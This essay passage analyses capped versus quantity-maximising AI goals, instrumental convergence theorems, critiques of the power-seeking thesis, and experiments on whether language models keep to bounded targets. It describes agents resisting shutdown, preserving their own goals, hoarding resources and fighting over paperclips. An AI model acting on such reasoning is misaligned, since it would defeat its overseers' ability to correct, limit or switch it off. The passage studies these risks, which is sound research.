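Suppose each agent could fight for a factory that can make a million paperclips. An agent that fights wins with probability 0.6 and gets nothing if it loses. The quantity agent would accept no fewer than 600,000 paperclips to give up the fight. For the square-root agent, fighting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1,000 = 600, so it would accept 600², or 360,000. An agent with utility n/(n + 1) would accept two, and the at-least-one and exactly-one agents would accept one.

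A capped agent will therefore accept a very small offer instead of fighting, if the other side can be trusted. Suppose instead that the other side keeps its promises 95 per cent of the time and the agent would win the fight 96 per cent of the time. The at-least-one agent now fights, and offering it more paperclips makes no difference, because a larger amount doesn't make up for a lower chance of getting any. The quantity agent would accept a promise of about 1.01 million paperclips, if the other side had that many.

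The exactly-one agent also conflicts more with others. Because it counts every paperclip in existence, it has a reason to stop anyone else from making one and to destroy any that they make. It always has this reason, since a second paperclip could appear at any time before the end. The at-least-one agent has no objection to others making paperclips. A designer can remove most of the conflict by having the exactly-one agent count only the paperclips it makes itself.

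### Value left to gain and resources used

People often call a capped goal modest. This can mean that the agent has little value left to gain, which follows directly from the utility function. It can also mean that the agent will use few resources, but that needs further assumptions, because an agent with no other use for its resources would use any amount of them for even a tiny gain.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined an agent that was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis. One proof would completely satisfy this goal, but the agent turned the planet and everyone on it into computers to find it.

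How much a capped agent uses depends on what resources cost it and how fast they reduce its doubt. Suppose that spending r units leaves a 0.01/r chance of failure, and that each unit costs the agent c in utility. The total loss, 0.01/r + cr, is smallest when

r = √(0.01/c).

The agent spends 100 units if c is one millionth, 100,000 if c is one trillionth, and everything it can get if c is zero. Dividing c by a million multiplies its spending by a thousand. In the earlier case, where each check halved the remaining doubt, the same change added only 20 checks, so doubt that shrinks slowly is much more dangerous. The quantity agent is more dangerous still. If each unit of resources makes one paperclip, it spends everything whenever c is less than 1.

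Some goals give an agent a reason not to gather resources. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would be irrational for this agent because it would delay the milk. If the goal were simply to deliver the milk at some point, the delay wouldn't matter.

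### Counting the goals that favour more options

Many writers on AI safety expect agents with very different goals to want the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a mathematical version of it, and single-outcome goals are its simplest case.

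Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left road leads to end state A, and the right road leads to a junction where the agent can choose end state B, C or D. The agent stays permanently in whichever end state it reaches. Suppose also that there are four possible goals, each of which gives reward 1 in a different end state and 0 everywhere else. The left road is best for the goal that rewards A, and the right road is best for the other three.

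The general proof works by swapping rewards.

1. Take any reward function that makes the left road strictly better. A must then have a higher reward than B, C or D.
2. Swap the rewards of A and B. The highest reward is now on the right, so the right road is strictly better.
3. Different reward functions stay different after the swap. So among all the ways of rearranging a given set of rewards, at least as many favour the right road as favour the left.

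The theorem applies to any choice between two options that lead to separate sets of end states, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. It assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time. If A is the state of being switched off, avoiding A is best under most rearrangements of the rewards, and Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would tend to resist shutdown.

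The theorem applies equally to single-outcome goals and quantity goals. Suppose the four end states contain 1, 2, 3 and 4 paperclips in some order, and the agent wants as many as possible. The right road is best in 18 of the 24 possible orders, which is again three quarters. The two kinds of agent differ in how much they lose by taking the wrong road. If A is the state with four paperclips and someone forces the quantity agent to go right, it still gets three. A single-outcome agent on the wrong road gets nothing, so it has more reason to resist.

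We can learn little from the count about an agent whose goal we already know. If its target is at A, it goes left. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't pick rewards by shuffling them, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward that avoids bad incentives. They also say that the theorem doesn't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power, since it covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe.

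More power isn't always worth a detour either. Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many goals. In one of their examples, a road that leads to three end states has more power than a road that leads to two (3/4 against 2/3, when rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1). But the road with more power is longer, so it is best only when the third end state has the highest reward, which happens one time in three.

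A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption that policies are optimal. It extends the result to any procedure that chooses according to the expected utility of outcomes, and to many others that a designer can redirect from one outcome to another.

### Gallow's criticism

Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but most people sensibly don't try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes time and will probably fail. An argument about what an agent will do has to include the time an attempt would take and its chance of failure.

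To test the convergence thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. The value Sia gives each possible world is independent of the others, has the same average for every world, and is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it. In a one-off decision between any two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if the options are "seize the factory" and "leave it alone".

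Gallow does find three biases. One is that, with three or more options and normally distributed desires, Sia somewhat favours options that leave less to chance. In one illustration, she picks the most predictable option 38 per cent of the time and the least predictable 29 per cent. Another is that she tends to keep her own desires. For example, changing them might lead her to take prize a, while keeping them would let her choose between a and b. The three possible results are then changing her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting a, and keeping them and getting b. If the values of these results are independent and come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best two times in three.

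Finally, Sia favours choices that lead to more choices. If ten prizes appear one at a time and taking one ends the game, the first is the best only one time in ten, so she usually waits. The fork works the same way. But Gallow notes that this bias needn't favour survival. Suppose Sia can end the game safely or play Russian roulette, and she faces the same choice again each time she survives. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so if she picks a plan in advance, she is more likely to play than to stop.

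Gallow concludes that these biases give at most weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. That seems right for desires drawn in this way, but single-outcome goals don't fit the assumptions. Suppose the right road now leads to B, C or D at random, with no further choice. On Gallow's result, Sia is as likely to prefer the left road as the right. Yet three of the four single-outcome goals still favour the right, because it offers a one-in-three chance of the target and the left offers none. Such a goal gives one outcome a high value and all the others the same low value, so its values aren't evenly spread around their average. Adding four opposite goals, each of which is to avoid one end state, restores the balance, since three of those favour the left. Someone who knows only that an agent has a single-outcome goal should therefore expect a stronger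 tendency to keep outcomes possible than Gallow's model implies.

Later work mostly narrows the thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that it has some truth but may not predict much, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences establishes a version of the thesis strong enough to support the case for existential risk. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* challenges even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

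Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. For an all-or-nothing goal, the obvious account is that an action promotes the goal if it raises the probability of the target. For a goal that grows with quantity, probability alone isn't enough, because an action can raise the chance of getting some paperclips while lowering the expected number.

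### Whether language models respect a limit

These arguments assume that an agent acts on its utility function. A designer who gives a language model a bounded goal also needs to know whether the model will keep to the bound. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in simple text simulations. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps and saw the full history of its actions and rewards at every step.

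In the simplest set-point task, each model had to keep a level close to a target. At each step, the level changed at random by between −5 and +3, and the model chose how much to add. The model earned one point per unit added, but if the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost ten points for every unit of that distance. Both models mostly succeeded.

They did much worse when they had to maintain two independent levels, although the rules for each were the same. They also struggled with a task that had no set-point, in which they divided up to ten units per step between two totals. The rewards were logarithmic, so each added unit was worth less as a total grew, and there was a penalty for imbalance. The table lists some of the failures.

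| Task | Model | Early behaviour | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two set-points | GPT-4o mini | Both levels near their targets until about step 42 | One level 227 above its target |
| Two set-points | GPT-4o mini | One level begins to climb at step 8 | That level 10,978 above a target of 100 |
| Two totals | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Roughly even split for five steps | Totals of 1,076 and 154 |
| Two totals, with a hint to balance them | GPT-4o mini | Even split at step 1 | Totals of 125 and 1,105 |

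In the most extreme run, the model raised the amount it added in steps of five, up to 325 units. None of this was a good way to earn points. In the unbalanced Claude run, the two totals earned about 254 points before penalties, whereas an even split would have earned about 337. The hint helped. In another run with the hint, Claude finished with totals of 659 and 571.

The results don't show that the models had a hidden goal of obtaining unlimited quantities. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several other explanations, including that a model copies the pattern of its own recent actions. A sequence that rises by five each time looks much like such copying. They report no overall failure rates, and both models date from 2024, so the tests show that such failures happen but not how common they are, especially in current models.

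Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, cite an argument that set-point goals are safer because they lower the stakes of each objective and reduce the incentive for extreme behaviour. Bounding an objective does lower its stakes, but the effect on behaviour is less certain, because a set-point agent resembles the exactly-one agent with a tolerance added. It opposes excess as well as shortage, and might use many resources to prevent disturbances. Several set-points help if they compete for the same resources, since guarding one then leaves less for the others.

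*Compiled Agency* (2026) examined when coding agents stop working on programs that play games, including StarCraft II and Civilization. Agents that reached the highest possible score stopped earlier than the rest, but only after some further polishing. In the roguelike, a dungeon game, 91 per cent of sessions never reached the maximum. How much work the agents did before ending those sessions depended mainly on the model and hardly at all on the game. For seven of nine models, the last test usually repeated an unchanged program, mostly on game seeds the agent had already used. A tenth model, Astra, behaved more like an agent with a definite goal. When a final check failed, it always fixed the program and tested it again.

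*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) finds a similar gap in agents that search for information, which could judge their results useless and still keep searching. Permission to answer without evidence made one small model, Qwen3-8B, stop earlier, but it did so whether or not it had found anything. When told how many steps they had, agents tended to stop at the deadline. A designer who wants an agent to stop once it has enough may therefore do better to enforce the limit from outside than to rely on the wording of the goal.

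### Narrow targets and quantity in ethics

Moral philosophers face a similar choice when they ask how good the future could be. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, assigns extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. It defines a "mostly-great" future as one worth more than 0.5, and argues that on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures reaches that level.

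On a view where value grows with resources, only a narrow range of futures counts as mostly great, even though more is always better. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value is proportional to resources, a flourishing civilisation that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one part in 20 billion of what is possible. A mostly-great future needs at least half of the achievable value, which means using most of those galaxies in nearly the best way.

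Putting an upper limit on value doesn't necessarily widen the range of outcomes that score highly. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small that its value is still roughly proportional to resources. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends heavily on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose it values them separately and symmetrically, and that a happy society around one star already gets halfway to the upper limit. Then a single star system of bad things gets halfway to the lower limit, and the total can't exceed half the upper limit even if the other 10²² or so stars are wonderful.

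Adding up good and bad things before applying the limit avoids this problem and gives a broad target. But when vast amounts of good and bad cancel out, adding one happy solar system could move the future from no better than extinction to mostly great. Forethought finds that implausible, and also thinks there are serious objections to limiting only the difference humanity makes. A supporter of broad targets could reply that proportional views have implausible results too. On those views, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed utopia in our solar system.

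Partial success still counts when a target is narrow in this sense. Moving from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as moving from 0.45 to 0.55, and the 0.5 threshold is only a convenient marker. The target is narrow relative to the futures that would be likely if nobody seriously tried to bring about the best one. As with the pointer, we can infer little from this about what happens when someone does try. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives aircraft as an example. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet powered flight is common because people designed for it.
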